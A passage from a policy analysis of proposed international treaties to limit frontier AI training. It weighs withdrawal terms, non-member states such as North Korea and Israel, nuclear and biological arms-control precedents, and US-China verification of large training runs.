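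If the United States and China halted development, North Korea could also catch up more easily, because the leading models would stop improving. Without a halt, it could spend years building a model that is out of date when it finishes. An agreement could probably hold for a few years with two states outside it, provided that members kept control of new chips and watched for smuggling. After that, it would weaken as the compute needed to build advanced models fell.

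Israel is a harder test than North Korea because it buys American chips legally and has many more AI engineers. The draft treaty requires members to refuse chip sales to non-members, which would put strong pressure on Israel because chips become outdated within a few years. But the United States would have to apply that pressure to a close ally. If it made an exception, China could reasonably suspect that American companies would move forbidden work to Israel.

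Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, would let members withdraw with four months' notice if a state outside the treaty acquired enough chips to train at the treaty's limit. That is about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice and the surrender of all large clusters. Finke's version is easier to sign, but it could collapse at the first credible rumour of a secret project. The stricter version would deter casual withdrawal, but a government determined to build superintelligence would be unlikely to surrender its chips first.

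Finke also recommends a fixed period of restraint, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume. This might reassure governments that fear giving up AI's benefits permanently. But companies would know when the limits end, and could stockpile data and chips to race ahead then.

### Nuclear and biological weapons as precedents

Nuclear arms control is the usual model for proposals of this kind, but only part of the AI problem resembles it.

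| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Large training runs | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors can find | Reactors and enrichment plants | Little that differs from civilian laboratories | Large data centres | The release, but not all the copies |
| Who could break the rules | Few states | Many states and some groups | A few states and companies | Anyone with a copy and enough chips |
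| System for checking | More than 700 sites under IAEA monitoring | No routine inspections | Mostly prototypes | None after release |

The Biological Weapons Convention shows the risk of relying on states' promises about things that are easy to hide. The Soviet Union helped bring it into force in 1975, then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. A treaty that banned small AI training runs without a way to detect them would invite the same kind of cheating.

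The 1963 test ban, a more encouraging precedent, prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because the parties couldn't reliably detect them. An AI treaty could likewise begin by covering only training runs so large that rivals would notice the data centres. It would not cover dangerous work below that size, but each side could be fairly sure that the other was complying.

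The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and has probably kept the number of nuclear-armed states well below what it would otherwise have been. It has been less effective with Israel and North Korea, two states that would matter to an AI agreement. Israel never joined, and most experts believe it has nuclear weapons, though it has never confirmed this. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Finke notes that the United Nations doesn't recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but neither this position nor sanctions made North Korea disarm.

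Iran joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, but its compliance has been in dispute for more than two decades. It agreed to tighter limits in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions, but the United States left that deal in 2018. In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Iran's critics blame its undeclared nuclear work and its growing stock of enriched uranium. Tehran is likely to conclude that accepting inspections did not protect it, since it was bombed while Israel and North Korea, which are outside the treaty, kept their nuclear weapons. That gives Iran and North Korea very little reason to open their data centres to foreign inspectors.

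### Whether rivalry rules out agreement

Sceptics can argue that no current method of verification would be good enough if AI started to improve itself quickly. One hidden project could then give a state a permanent lead, so a rival would need near certainty that no such project existed. A halt would also keep China in second place, and the United States would give up its technological lead, as Scher and colleagues admit. Inspectors would have to enter data centres that armies and intelligence agencies may also use. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that even safety talks are vulnerable to doubts about intent, access and verification while the two countries compete over chips and military uses. A president who calls the danger a hoax also has no reason to accept a halt or inspections.

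Enemies have made arms treaties before, which suggests that AI rivals could too. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the 1963 test ban less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Baker and colleagues think an AI-enabled terrorist attack or a near miss could also prompt an agreement. An AI that nobody controls would harm both China and the United States, whichever built it, so each would have a reason to stop its own dangerous projects as well as its rival's. A treaty could work without detecting every violation if it made cheating risky enough that restraint looked better. Large projects would be harder to hide because they involve many people and a lot of equipment.

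There are some signs that this view is gaining support. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, sees the two countries beginning to agree on the importance of AI safety. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that employees of the leading companies asked Washington in July to help build the tools for a slowdown. In November, American, Chinese and European researchers published a joint paper on verification. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, explore human oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure monitoring, which they say vary in maturity. These researchers and employees cannot commit a government to an agreement, but they can prepare methods that governments might later accept.

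The sceptics have the better argument about a halt at 10²⁴ operations, because enforcing it would require finding very small clusters and policing research. Their case against a limit on only the largest training runs is much weaker, because a violator would need many thousands of chips for months and other countries would have a fair chance of noticing. Such a limit would not stop hacking with today's open models or prevent every route to superintelligence, but it could slow the most expensive part of the race without relying on trust.

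IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Two years later, a treaty limiting the size of underground tests, which had gone unratified since 1974, came into force. American and Chinese scientists could begin a similar experiment with one test cluster, each side trying to hide forbidden training from the other's instruments. They could use open-weight models, which both sides already have, so neither would have to reveal a secret.
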